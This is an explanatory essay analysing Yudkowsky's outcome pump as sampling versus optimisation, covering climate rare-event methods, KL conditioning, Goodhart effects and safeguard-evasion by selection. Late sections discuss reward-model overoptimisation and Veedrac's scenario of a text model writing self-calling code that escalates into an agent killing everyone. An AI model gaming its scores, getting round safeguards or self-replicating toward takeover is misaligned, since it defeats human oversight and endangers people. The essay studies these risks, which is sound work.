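These extreme summers looked much like the dice that average 4.5. The temperature still rose and fell by 5 to 10 degrees over weeks, as it normally does, but around a warmer average. The jet stream, the band of strong wind that guides weather across the Atlantic, lay further north over Europe than usual. Ragone and colleagues did not find the single stationary block of high pressure that many earlier papers proposed, though they warned that another model might behave differently. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) describes such seasonal extremes as the result of "chaining together a sequence of moderate anomalies".

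Short heatwaves are harder to steer towards. The method for long ones favours simulations that are already warm, but today's temperature is a poor predictor of a hot week at the end of the month. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) solved this in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* by training an AI model on 100 years of Plasim weather and using its forecasts to decide which simulations to copy. Plasim still produced the weather itself.

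They tested the method on week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, and ran Plasim 50,000 times without selection as a check. Their method needed 400 simulations to give accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while the same number without selection was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The older method, which copied simulations that were already warm, stopped finding hotter weeks beyond about the once-in-100-years level, which falsely suggested that heatwaves could get no worse.

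For events that come once in 10,000 years, the saving was mostly more than a hundredfold, but for France on one measure it peaked at 25-fold and fell to tenfold for the rarest events. The selected heatwaves over France also developed like those in the 50,000 runs, with high pressure forming over the British Isles three days beforehand and then moving east. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether Plasim's rarest heatwaves resemble real ones.

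A related method starts from extremes that a model has already produced. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses 3,600 simulations of heatwaves around Paris, all derived from three original simulations. Each one restarts an original between 4 and 15 days before the heatwave's peak, with changes to the humidity no larger than a computer's rounding errors. The weather soon differs substantially from the original. A pump that rewound time by a week could likewise reach substantially different weather, even if chance made only tiny changes at first.

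Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) avoided the search in *Extremes on Rewind*. They used an AI model that generates 66 hours of weather all at once and can fill in the earlier hours when given only the last moment. For each of three disasters, they fixed the end and generated 1,000 histories leading up to it. In the large-scale pressure pattern, these histories had 84–89% of the spread of ordinary forecasts. Other researchers have adjusted the starting weather until a simulation produced a worse heatwave, but that explores only small departures from what happened.

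One of the disasters was the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, when temperatures climbed very quickly. All 1,000 generated histories started warmer than the real weather, by up to 5.8°C, and stayed warm. Persistent heat may be a more likely way to reach such a temperature than a sudden rise. The pattern may also come from a flaw in the model, which also underestimated the daily warming when it ran forwards from the real starting weather. Lin and colleagues caution that not all of their histories are physically realistic.

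## Is sampling conditioned on an outcome a form of optimisation?

The pump seems like an optimiser because it reliably produces an unlikely result, but it does this by discarding failures, which resembles sampling. Under most definitions of optimisation that researchers have proposed, the pump is an optimiser. The main exception is a definition that requires an optimiser to search through options internally. These classifications don't determine whether the pump would rescue the mother or blow up the building, because the same definition can cover both samplers and maximisers.

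### Counting bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of saying how much of the space of possibilities each one takes up. To score a result, we add up the share of the space that does at least as well:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

A one-in-eight result scores 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20.

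The baseline distribution is the natural way to measure the space for the pump. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, also starts from a default distribution, which can represent what someone expects if they don't act. With a yes-or-no wish, all successes rank equally. If S is the set of outcomes in which the wish comes true, and P(S) is its baseline probability, the pump scores log₂(1/P(S)) bits. In the invented figures for the fire, the mother had a 30% chance of leaving the building within 20 minutes, so that wish scores 1.7 bits. The wish for her to be 100 metres away within 5 seconds scores about 26.6 bits.

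Graded wishes can be measured on the same scale. In the money machine example, $10 scores 0 bits because every payout is at least as good, $100 scores 6.5 bits and $1,000 scores 10. The average score rises from 0.08 bits with the pump off to 1.4 at k = 1 and 9.9 at k = 3. On this measure, the sampling and maximising readings differ only in degree.

The measure does not depend on how the result came about. One commenter objected that it leaves out the number of trials. Another later suggested separating power (how improbable the result is) from effort (how much searching it took). The two pumps have the same power, but the looping pump may need millions of runs, while the single-history pump needs one.

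An outcome can also score bits by luck, as when a fair die lands on six and gets 2.6 bits with no optimiser involved. Yudkowsky therefore adds that calling something an optimiser has to improve our predictions. If we already know that a coin always comes up heads, claiming that it wants heads doesn't improve them. Calling something an optimiser is more useful when we can predict the result but not the intermediate steps. The pump at the fire meets this standard, since the user can't tell whether the mother will take the stairs or a ladder, but can be confident that she will end up outside.

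The score also depends on whose ranking we use. The explosion scores about 20 bits if we rank outcomes after 20 minutes by the mother's distance, but almost none if we rank them by what the user wants, because nearly every other outcome is at least as good.

### Reaching the target despite disturbances

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, bases his definition on robustness instead of improbability. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction. It must also keep heading for the same targets if something disturbs it on the way.

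A team of builders on a construction site is an example of an optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back and still finish the house. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an example, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

Suppose we connect an outcome pump to the billiard table and wish for all the balls to stop in the left half. They will stop there even if someone moves one of them, as long as chance can vary their collisions enough. The pump has turned the table into an optimising system. Similarly, if someone locks the front door during the fire, the mother still ends up outside, but by another route.

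Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target. The pump is very easy to retarget, since the user only has to hold up a different photograph. A ball rolling into a valley also has a target, but no tiny change to the ball or the valley will make it roll somewhere else.

The weak point is the word "small", because Flint gives no threshold for it and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. He excludes the universe's drift towards disorder because disordered states make up almost all possible states, so the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. A pump with a wish that had a 99% chance of coming true anyway would be weak for the same reason.

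It is also unclear whether the pump's world evolves towards its target. In the looping picture, a failed run leaves the next run no closer to success, and in the single-history picture, nothing visibly pulls the only run towards the target. The robustness appears only when we compare what would have happened from different starting points.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimisation" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can only follow one path, so it has to adjust its course using what its sensors detect along the way.

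The looping pump is a selection process. Each run tries out a complete evening, and a reset removes all its effects. The later post *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with a very similar machine, which can teleport its owner to any point in space and back so they can look for a target by visiting places.

Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. He considers its power limited because it works only once, and natural selection much more powerful because it repeats. The pump repeats too, but it doesn't build on earlier runs, so the thousandth is no more likely to succeed than the first. The climate scientists' algorithms were closer to natural selection because they copied the most promising simulations and continued from there.

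The single-history pump looks more like control, because it takes one path and hits a target that is small compared with everything else that could have happened. But it has no means of steering the mother towards the stairs or correcting her if she turns the wrong way.

Demski does not formally define selection or control, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The outcome pump supports this suggestion. The two pictures of how it works give identical probabilities, so its user could never tell whether it was a selector or something more like a controller.

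### Searching inside the machine

Demski also quotes a stricter definition, which other researchers proposed in 2019 for AI systems. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designers did the optimising and the cap itself runs no search.

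On this definition, the pump is not an optimiser. It has an explicit objective, because it stores the future function, but the outside world produces the possible evenings one at a time, and the pump doesn't store or simulate them. It also never compares one evening with another, since it only checks each against its acceptance probability.

This verdict depends on where the trials take place. If a computer inside the pump could simulate the evening perfectly, rerun the simulation until the mother got out, and then make that version happen, the pump would be searching internally. People who want to know how an AI system plans have good reason to care about this difference, but it would not change the mother's chances. Demski also points out that the definition excludes plants, and probably guided missiles, although both can reach difficult targets.

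### The optimisation problem that conditioning solves

There is also a mathematical argument that conditioning is optimisation. It uses the KL divergence from the dice example, here between any distribution Q and the baseline P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x))

Suppose someone wants to make S certain while changing the baseline as little as possible. Every outcome x in S has baseline probability P(x) = P(S) × P(x|S), where P(x|S) is its probability after conditioning. Substituting this into the formula gives, for any Q that makes S certain,

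KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(S)) + KL(Q‖P(·|S))

The first term is the same for every Q. The second is never negative, and is zero only when Q is the conditioned distribution. So conditioning gives the distribution closest to the baseline among all those that make the wish certain. Its divergence from the baseline is log(1/P(S)), which in base 2 equals Yudkowsky's score for a yes-or-no wish.

If the wish is for a fair die to land on an even number, conditioning on that outcome gives two, four and six equal chances, and the resulting distribution diverges from the original by 1 bit. Placing the die with the six on top also guarantees an even number, but the divergence is about 2.6 bits.

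Graded wishes solve a related problem. Let the objective be the average log acceptance probability minus the divergence from the baseline:

J(Q) = Σ Q(x) log a(x) − KL(Q‖P)

Combining the two sums gives

J(Q) = Σ Q(x) log(P(x)a(x) / Q(x))

By the reset formula, P(x)a(x) equals Z × P′(x), where P′ is the distribution the pump produces. Therefore

J(Q) = log Z − KL(Q‖P′)

The divergence is zero when Q equals P′ and positive otherwise, so the pump's distribution maximises J, and the maximum is log Z.

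We can check this with Yudkowsky's coin, which has acceptance probabilities of 0.01 for heads and 0.99 for tails. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Chance of tails | Average log a(x) | Divergence from a fair coin | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.308 | 0 | −2.308 |
| 90% | −0.470 | 0.368 | −0.838 |
| 99% | −0.056 | 0.637 | −0.693 |
| 100% | −0.010 | 0.693 | −0.703 |

The best value is at 99% tails, which is what the pump produces, and it equals log Z = log 0.5. Tails every time would improve the first term slightly but increase the divergence by more.

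Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, derives a general version of this identity, but stresses that an update which solves such a problem isn't always literally the result of conditioning. The pump's update is, because the acceptance probability is the chance of a definite event, the pump letting the outcome stand.

Engineers have used the same mathematics for planning. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) studies problems in which the penalty for controlling a system is the KL divergence of its controlled behaviour from its uncontrolled behaviour. The best strategy multiplies the uncontrolled probabilities by an exponential of the other penalties and rescales them, as a graded wish does.

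In an example from Kappen and colleagues, a tower of four blocks has to move from the first of four positions on a ring to the third. Without control, the blocks move at random to neighbouring positions. The researchers fixed the tower's position at the start and the end, and calculated the probability of each random move given both. The first block was equally likely to go left or right, since both routes are the same length. They got a sensible plan from these conditional probabilities by taking the most probable move at each step. The plan spread the blocks out, one per position, and then rebuilt the tower at the third position.

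### What imitating success optimises

A common way to train AI systems is to collect many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the system to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proved exactly which optimisation problem this solves.

In Russo's setting, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An old policy makes the attempts, and every attempt ends in either success or failure. The new policy takes each action as often as the old one did in that state during successful attempts:

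π₊(a|s) = P(action a | state s, success)

Russo shows that π₊ maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement in the success rate, subject to a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. The estimate is the sum

L(π) = Σ d₀(s) π(a|s) A(s, a)

over all states and actions. Here d₀(s) is how often the old policy visits state s on average, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much action a raises the chance of success compared with the old policy's average in that state. It is a first-order estimate because it ignores how the new policy would change which states come up.

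The limit uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)²

Russo sums this divergence over states, weighting each state by how often successful attempts visit it. The total may not exceed the sum, with the same weights, of a quantity he calls action-influence. A state's action-influence is the variance in the chance of success across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of the average chance. It is large when the choice of action matters a lot. The old policy's behaviour determines the limit, so nobody has to set it by hand.

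The theorem requires a yes-or-no measure of success, a fixed old policy, and some chance of success from every state before the end. It also assumes that the new policy copies the conditional probabilities exactly, whereas a real system learns them from limited data.

Russo's simplest example has two arms to pull, with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%. The old policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Among its successes, 49.5% come from the first arm and 50.5% from the second. The new policy imitates the successes, so it pulls the arms in those proportions. Its success rate is 50.005%, a relative improvement of 0.0001. The chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are also 0.0001, consistent with the theorem. An optimiser in the everyday sense would always pull the better arm, which would raise the success rate from 50% to 50.5%. Imitation achieves only 1% of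 that increase.

Under the theorem's conditions, imitating success never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, it hardly changes anything. But this guarantee covers only the kind of success used to select the attempts. In another of Russo's examples, 99 erratic arms have an average reward of 0.5 and one reliable arm has an average of 0.9. Keeping only attempts with rewards above a moderately high threshold favours the reliable arm. If the threshold is too high, the erratic arms supply most of the successes, and imitating those successes lowers the average reward.

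The outcome pump would do much better with the two arms. In the runs it accepted, someone following the old policy would also pull them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, but every pull would succeed. Russo distinguishes successful actions, which a policy can copy, from the lucky events that helped them, which it can't. The pump keeps both, so his theorem describes what someone can learn from the pump's successful histories, while the KL results describe the pump itself. The two coincide when the actions determine everything that follows, because success then depends on no luck beyond the choice of actions.

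### Why this may prove too little

If solving an optimisation problem makes the pump an optimiser, then by the same reasoning the air is one too. Gravity pulls air molecules down and their random motion spreads them out, so the air gets thinner with height. At equilibrium, the molecules have the distribution that minimises their free energy, which is their average energy minus temperature times entropy. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) connects such equilibrium distributions to the mathematics of inference and control.

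The pump could imitate this too. Suppose it placed a molecule at a random height and accepted the result with probability exp(−h/H), where h is the height and H is about 8.4 kilometres, for air at a uniform 15°C. Accepted molecules would thin out with height exactly as air does at equilibrium. The pump's J is then, up to a constant, minus the free energy divided by the temperature (in suitable units), so maximising J minimises the free energy, but few people would say that the air is trying to achieve anything.

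Blumenthal and colleagues also show how to write classical mechanics as a control problem in which velocity is the control. Even the path of a thrown ball then counts as a solution to something like an optimisation problem, although it need not be a true minimum.

A commenter on a post by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described an even simpler trick, which turns any function into a search by inventing an objective that scores the function's actual output one and everything else zero. By that standard, a calculator adding two and two is searching for the highest-scoring number, which is four.

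The same distribution can solve several optimisation problems. Conditioning gives the closest distribution to the baseline that makes the wish certain, whether we measure closeness by KL divergence or chi-squared. Ortega similarly notes that adding the same amount to every outcome's reward leaves the resulting distribution unchanged, so we can't recover the original rewards from behaviour alone. Finding a problem that the pump solves therefore doesn't show that the pump has the goal of solving it.

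The better argument for calling the pump an optimiser is that it reaches whatever target the user sets, despite obstacles, which air at equilibrium can't do. Flint's definition captures this difference, unlike the KL formula.

### The price of an improbable result

The KL formula also shows how the pump differs from a plain maximiser, because the divergence term penalises improbability. In the 20-minute example, a distribution that guaranteed a live rescue by firefighters would have a divergence of 2 bits, and one that guaranteed the explosion would have about 20. The pump's mixture of ordinary successes has 1.7 bits, the lowest possible for any distribution that guarantees the wish.

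A plain maximiser ignores how probable each outcome is under the baseline. If its goal is distance, it selects the explosion over the firefighters because 100 metres is more than 50. If its goal is only to get the mother outside, the two outcomes tie and it could select either. The pump is far more likely to produce the rescue by firefighters, because the baseline makes that 250,000 times as likely as the explosion.

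Commenters debated this difference under Turner's post about AI systems that exploit flaws in whatever scores their plans. One complained that some people treat sampling from a conditional model and searching for the highest-scoring option as effectively the same. Another replied with the KL argument, describing conditioning as maximisation with a penalty for departing from the model. After discussing it privately, they agreed that conditioning solves a maximisation problem over distributions, but the first commenter still saw no reason to think that drawing one sample solves a maximisation problem over samples.

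A third participant gave an example using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Someone who wants a 600-token essay praising a company (tokens are words or parts of words) could have the model write five essays and keep the most positive. Or they could score every possible essay for positivity, adjust each score for the essay's probability under the model, and choose the essay with the highest adjusted score. The participant expected the first method to work reasonably well and the second to produce something like the word "good" repeated 600 times. This difference seemed to contradict the KL argument.

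The reply was that the second method isn't the one in the KL argument. KL divergence is a property of a whole distribution, so it can't be calculated by giving each essay its own penalty. A biased coin shows why this matters. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Samples nearly always contain around 60 heads because so many sequences do. If the user wishes for an even number of heads, all heads is still the most probable successful sequence, but the pump will give them about 60 heads.

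Even a maximiser that considers probability can behave very differently from the pump. If it picks the single outcome with the best combination of score and probability, it may pick a strange one that almost never happens. To match the pump, it would have to choose the best distribution over outcomes and then draw from it at random.

### Guessing the answer to a hard puzzle

Although the pump doesn't plan, it can solve problems that normally require an enormous search. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), Scott Aaronson gives the example of a logical formula with many variables, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a correct one. The problem belongs to a large family called NP-complete problems, and a fast method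 for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

With postselection, the user sets every variable at random and keeps only the histories in which the formula is true. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible guesses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the single-history picture, the user flips a coin 300 times, checks the formula once and finds that the guess was right.

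This works only if a solution exists, since otherwise the pump would reset forever. A graded wish avoids this. Suppose the pump always accepts a correct guess and accepts a wrong one with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. If a solution exists, the pump is at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to end with a correct guess as with a wrong one, so a user who ends up with a wrong guess can be almost certain that there is no solution.

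The pump would need to be extremely reliable. Even if it broke only once in a trillion runs, it would almost always break before it solved a 300-variable puzzle with only a few solutions.

A quantum computer could do even more with postselection. Aaronson proved that the problems it could solve efficiently are exactly those in a class called PP. One of the hardest problems in PP is deciding whether at least half of the possible settings of a formula's variables make it true. Guessing one such setting doesn't answer that, because the total number could still be one short of half. The problems that an ordinary computer with postselection and random numbers could solve efficiently form a class called BPP_path, which lies within PP.

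Aaronson also considered a version without time travel, in which the user arranges to die in every branch of the universe where the computer fails. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), he uses the term "anthropic computing" for methods that make one's existence depend on a computer's output. This is the branch-destroying pump, with the solution to a puzzle as the desired outcome. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that the postselected time travel proposed by Lloyd and colleagues would also make hard problems solvable.

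Time travel can also solve hard problems without relying on a lucky guess. *Computers with closed timelike curves can solve hard problems* (Brun, 2002) describes a program for finding a factor of a large number. The program first checks whether a correct factor has arrived from the future. If so, it sends the factor back in time and stops. If not, it searches until it finds one and sends that back. But then a factor would have arrived at the start, contradicting the result of the first check. In the only consistent history, the factor is there from the beginning and the search never runs. The program still needs the search, because without it, receiving nothing would also be consistent.

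These examples show that selection can replace search. Someone who saw only the solved puzzle might reasonably infer that a powerful solver had produced it. But if a formula has ten solutions, the pump is equally likely to produce each of them, regardless of how neat or useful the solution is.

### Which disagreements matter?

Someone who calls the pump an optimiser and someone who calls it a sampler can agree on every probability for the 20-minute wish and disagree only about which word to use. Whether only the looping pump searches is also a question of word choice, since no user could tell it apart from the single-history pump.

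Whether the machine compares options internally can make a practical difference. A planner might send the mother to a staircase that it wrongly predicts will be clear. The pump would reset after that failure, because it checks the actual outcome. But a planner could phone the fire brigade itself, while the pump can only keep resetting until someone happens to call.

The sampling and maximising readings also lead to different predictions. Suppose a second fire engine parked nearby raises the baseline chance of a live rescue from 25% to 50%, while the chance that firefighters bring out her body stays at 5%. With a strict wish, a pump that samples would then produce a live rescue 91% of the time, up from 83%. A machine that maximised distance would still cause the explosion, because the engine doesn't change how far an explosion could throw her.

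Suppose instead that a helicopter has a one-in-10-million chance of carrying her a kilometre away. The distance maximiser would switch to the helicopter, but the pump would use it only about once in three million evenings.

The user of a sampling pump can therefore make a wish safer without rewording it, by making good outcomes more likely before pressing Enter. For example, calling the fire brigade first would help, though it would make no difference with a maximiser.

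## Does the pump work against the person who uses it?

At the end of Yudkowsky's story, the user reaches for the Emergency Regret Button and a flaming beam crushes them before they can press it. The timing makes the pump look like an adversary.

A pump could be adversarial in several senses. It would be malicious if it favoured results in which the user suffers, and evasive if it selected results because they get round the user's safeguards, whether or not anyone suffers. A pump that is neither might still produce results that look evasive. Yudkowsky's pump is not malicious, and it is evasive only if the future function is very steep, but with an ordinary wish its results can easily look evasive.

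### The argument about malice

When Kwa objected that the pump would usually rescue the mother, Habryka pointed out that the essay opens with the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors assume that the genie will use any loophole to make the wisher miserable. With a genie like that, the wisher couldn't count on getting the usual outcome. Habryka also thought the essay left open how the pump selects outcomes. For example, it might satisfy some complicated alien preferences along with the wish.

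The commenter who described the pump as just rerunning events replied that this rules out active subversion. The commenter read Yudkowsky as claiming that such a device is equivalent to a malicious genie, and said this claim could be false. Kwa added that a non-sentient device can't be interested in subverting anything. Habryka reread the essay and conceded that it does specify the mechanism. He still expected harmful results, but now because of physics and hard selection.

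In the reset formula, a malicious pump would have to be more likely to accept cruel results than kind ones that satisfied the wish equally well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a dam bursting upriver, which would put out the fire and carry the mother away, perhaps alive, but wipe out a town ten miles downstream. Under a strict wish, the pump accepts both the flood and a rescue by firefighters, so their relative odds stay the same. Someone could write a future function that rewards suffering, but the malice would then come from that person.

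In another exchange there, a commenter distinguished between genies that displease their users out of ignorance, those that do so knowingly and those that do so deliberately. The commenter thought an ignorant genie was manageable because the user could ask it to describe its plan and correct it before anything happened. The pump is extremely ignorant, but its user can't correct it this way because it has no plan to describe.

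### What the regret button selects

Suppose, using invented figures, that the wish has a 30% chance of coming true with the pump off. This is made up of a 10% chance that it comes true with a good result, a 19% chance that it does so with a bad result in which the user can press the regret button, and a 1% chance that it does so with a bad result in which they can't. Suppose also that the user never presses the button after a good result and always presses it after a bad one if they can, and that pressing it always causes a reset.

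| Result | Pump off | Strict wish, no button | Strict wish with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 33.3% | 90.9% |
| Bad, user can press | 19% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Bad, user can't press | 1% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Wish fails | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The button cuts the share of bad results from 67% to 9%. But in every bad result that remains, the user was unable to press the button, and the chance of this happening has nearly tripled.

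Nothing in the pump aims at the user, although someone who studied only the failures would conclude that it attacks its users, because something always keeps them from the button. In any single run, the chance of a bad result with the user unable to press the button is 1%, with or without the button. The button makes the pump discard the other bad results, so these make up a larger share of what remains. Similarly, if a greengrocer throws out every apple with a visible bruise, all the bad apples left in the shop will be rotten on the inside, but the inspection didn't cause the rot.

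A falling beam is only one reason the user might fail to press the button. The user might faint or drop the pump, or the button might jam. The mother might also walk out having breathed in enough smoke to die a week later, and the user wouldn't press the button because nothing seemed wrong. The pump keeps all these cases in their baseline proportions, so the more ordinary ones will usually be more common than falling beams.

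The button therefore doesn't explain the story's ending. In the earlier 20-minute example, a live rescue was 250,000 times as likely as the explosion. Even if every explosion also crushed the user, adding a button wouldn't change those odds.

### When the button makes things worse

Pressing the button replaces one result with a fresh draw from the results the pump accepts. This helps if the discarded result was worse than the average replacement.

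We can assign a harm of 0 to a good result, 1 to a bad result in which the user can press the button, and h to a bad result in which they can't. With the button, the average harm is h/11, because one accepted result in eleven is bad. The button therefore reduces the average harm if h is below 11 and increases it if h is above 11. If being crushed by a beam is 20 times as bad as an ordinary bad result, the average harm rises from 1.3 without the button to 1.8 with it.

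The danger grows when good results are rare. Suppose they have a baseline chance of only one in 2,000, and the other figures stay the same. Without the button, the user gets a bad result 99.95% of the time but would be unable to press one in only 5% of cases. With the button, they still get a bad result 99% of the time, and every one of those results leaves them unable to press it. An ordinary bad result might have left them able to call an ambulance. If pressing the button caused a reset only 90% of the time, the chance of ending up unable to press would be 34% instead of 99%.

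### Does the harm follow the safeguard?

One way to tell filtering from evasion is to improve the safeguard and see how much it helps. Suppose, in the original example, that a neighbour across the street has a second regret button and can press it in nine out of ten of the cases where the user can't. The baseline chance of a bad result that nobody can cancel falls from 1% to 0.1%. With a sampling pump, bad results fall from 9% of the total to 1%. An enemy who wanted to keep the buttons unpressed would also disable the neighbour, so the second button would help much less.

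A very steep future function can produce the same pattern as an enemy would. If it rises steeply enough with the mother's distance from the building, the most likely result is the one that throws her furthest while leaving every button unpressed. If the neighbour is also given a button, the most likely result becomes an explosion that disables both button holders. A third button would change the result again, as long as some way round all three remained physically possible.

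### Four ways for a measure to fail

Researchers also use "adversarial" for one of the Goodhart effects, which come from selecting hard on an imperfect measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. The pump can produce the first three by itself, and it can select histories in which someone else produces the fourth.

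In a regressional Goodhart effect, selecting for a high measure also selects for the noise in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The team will be very tall, but not as good at basketball as its height suggests. The pump's sensor errors are noise of this kind. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest Goodhart effect to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the noise.

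An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when selection favours extreme outcomes in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. At most fires, people 100 metres away are safer than people inside, but someone who gets 100 metres away within five seconds has probably been in an explosion. Typical outcomes avoid this problem, so a pump with a fairly likely wish mostly avoids it too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether very hard selection is useless or harmful depends on how heavy the tail of the measure's error is.

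In a causal Goodhart effect, the person using the measure does something that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a high barometer reading usually goes with fine weather, but pushing the needle up won't bring out the sun. The pump instead rewinds until the reading is high, which usually happens because the pressure is high. Suppose high pressure has a 30% chance, and the needle sticks at "high" on one in 1,000 of the other days. If the pump can rewind far enough for the weather to vary, the pressure will really be high in 99.8% of the results it accepts.

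But if the pump can rewind only ten minutes, and the pressure is already low, every high reading it produces will come from a stuck needle. The pump has a causal Goodhart effect when events before the starting point have already determined what the measure is supposed to track.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example, in which one AI model writes answers and another scores them. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. A pump that redrew whole answers until it got a long one would usually get an informative one, but if it could redraw only the last paragraph, it would mostly get padding.

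The adversarial kind requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. The pump isn't an agent, but the histories it selects from contain many. Suppose the user wishes for someone to offer a million dollars for their house tonight. If the chance of such an offer is 1 in 100,000 from an honest buyer and 1 in 1,000 from a swindler, the pump will produce a swindler 99% of the time.

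*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial kind is defined in terms of agents, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds have statistical definitions. The distinction matters for the regret button because a list of failures in which the user never reached the button could come from an enemy or from a filter, and we couldn't tell which from the list alone.

### Harm without intent

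It may not matter to someone under a flaming beam whether anything aimed it. In the 2022 post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, LessWrong writer Veedrac argues that danger doesn't depend on intent.

Veedrac imagines an AI model that predicts text. It has no wants and no memory, and each time it runs, it can do only about as much thinking as a human does in ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

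To write this program, the model only has to recognise that programs can call AI models and that this might be an effective way to get paperclips. It doesn't need a secret plan. In Veedrac's story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. If they had run it, it might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. But some copies of the model might also have noticed that their work was badly coordinated and written code to fix that. Further copies could then have improved that code, until the programs together formed a powerful agent that killed everyone in its pursuit of paperclips. Veedrac attributes this outcome to optimisation, writing "It killed you because it was optimised".

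Forbidding particular steps doesn't help much in this story. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one. If the user only wants advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which could kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong instructions. Veedrac thinks this happens because being extremely good at general tasks brings dangerous tools within reach. Veedrac calls this largely the same intuition as Yudkowsky's, but thinks Yudkowsky was concerned with searching over possible futures, whereas the post is about very good answers, however the system arrives at them.

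A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post objected that separating agency from optimisation power makes no sense on any reasonable definition of the two. Another commenter gave the example of an extremely precise measurement, where the equipment might be dangerous but the result is only a number on paper. The reply was that a measurement is safe because its narrow domain leaves little room for optimisation.

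The outcome pump supports Veedrac's point about intent, since a steep future function can defeat one safeguard after another without any intent. But Veedrac's argument is about exceptionally good answers, and a sampling pump gives exceptional results only when the wish requires them. If someone wishes for 1,000 paperclips by tomorrow, the paperclips will most likely come from a shop. No shop can supply a trillion, so a wish for that many makes dangerous machinery that could produce them a serious possibility.

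### Pumps that produce pumps

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that engineers improve a technology for its users at every stage of development, so a real pump wouldn't arrive with such dangerous defects. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump "can wish more powerful Outcome Pumps into existence", which can then do the same. Beyond some threshold, trial and error would no longer be enough, because methods that worked on a genie weaker than its user might fail on a stronger one. He compared this to natural selection producing humans.

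On the sampling reading, a pump can produce a better pump only if one might have appeared anyway, though the probability can be very small. Suppose a wish has a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of coming true in each run, and the pump breaks once in 10¹² runs. Then 99.9% of the time, the pump will break before granting the wish. Suppose instead that the user first wishes for a pump that breaks only once in 10¹⁸ runs, and that such a pump has a one-in-10¹⁰ chance of appearing in each run. The old pump will deliver it 99% of the time, and the new one will then grant the original wish 99.9% of the time.

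So Yudkowsky's chain can start if a better pump is much more likely to appear in a run than the current pump is to break, and it can continue only if the same is true at each step. The chain will stop if each improvement is so much harder than the last that its probability falls faster than the breakdown rate.

The condition is very hard to meet at a house fire. Even if loose parts could assemble themselves into a better pump through only 300 independent accidents, each with even odds, the chance would be about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the current pump would almost certainly break first. The condition would be much easier to meet in a laboratory whose engineers already knew how to build pumps and had a year to work on a new design. Veedrac's story is closer to the laboratory, because the AI model that the program needs is already running.

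A better pump could also appear without the user asking for one, as a means of granting some other wish. For the 20-minute rescue, the 1/Z bound means this is at most 3.3 times as likely as it was with the pump off. A better pump would be the usual means of rescue only if it were more likely than all the ordinary ways of getting the mother out combined.

A 30% wish is no more dangerous with the stronger pump. The stronger pump makes a difference only for wishes so unlikely that the weaker one would probably break before granting them. Yudkowsky's doubt about trial and error is reasonable here, because someone who had tested only the weaker pump would hardly ever have seen such a wish come true.

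## How much of a wish can be left unsaid?

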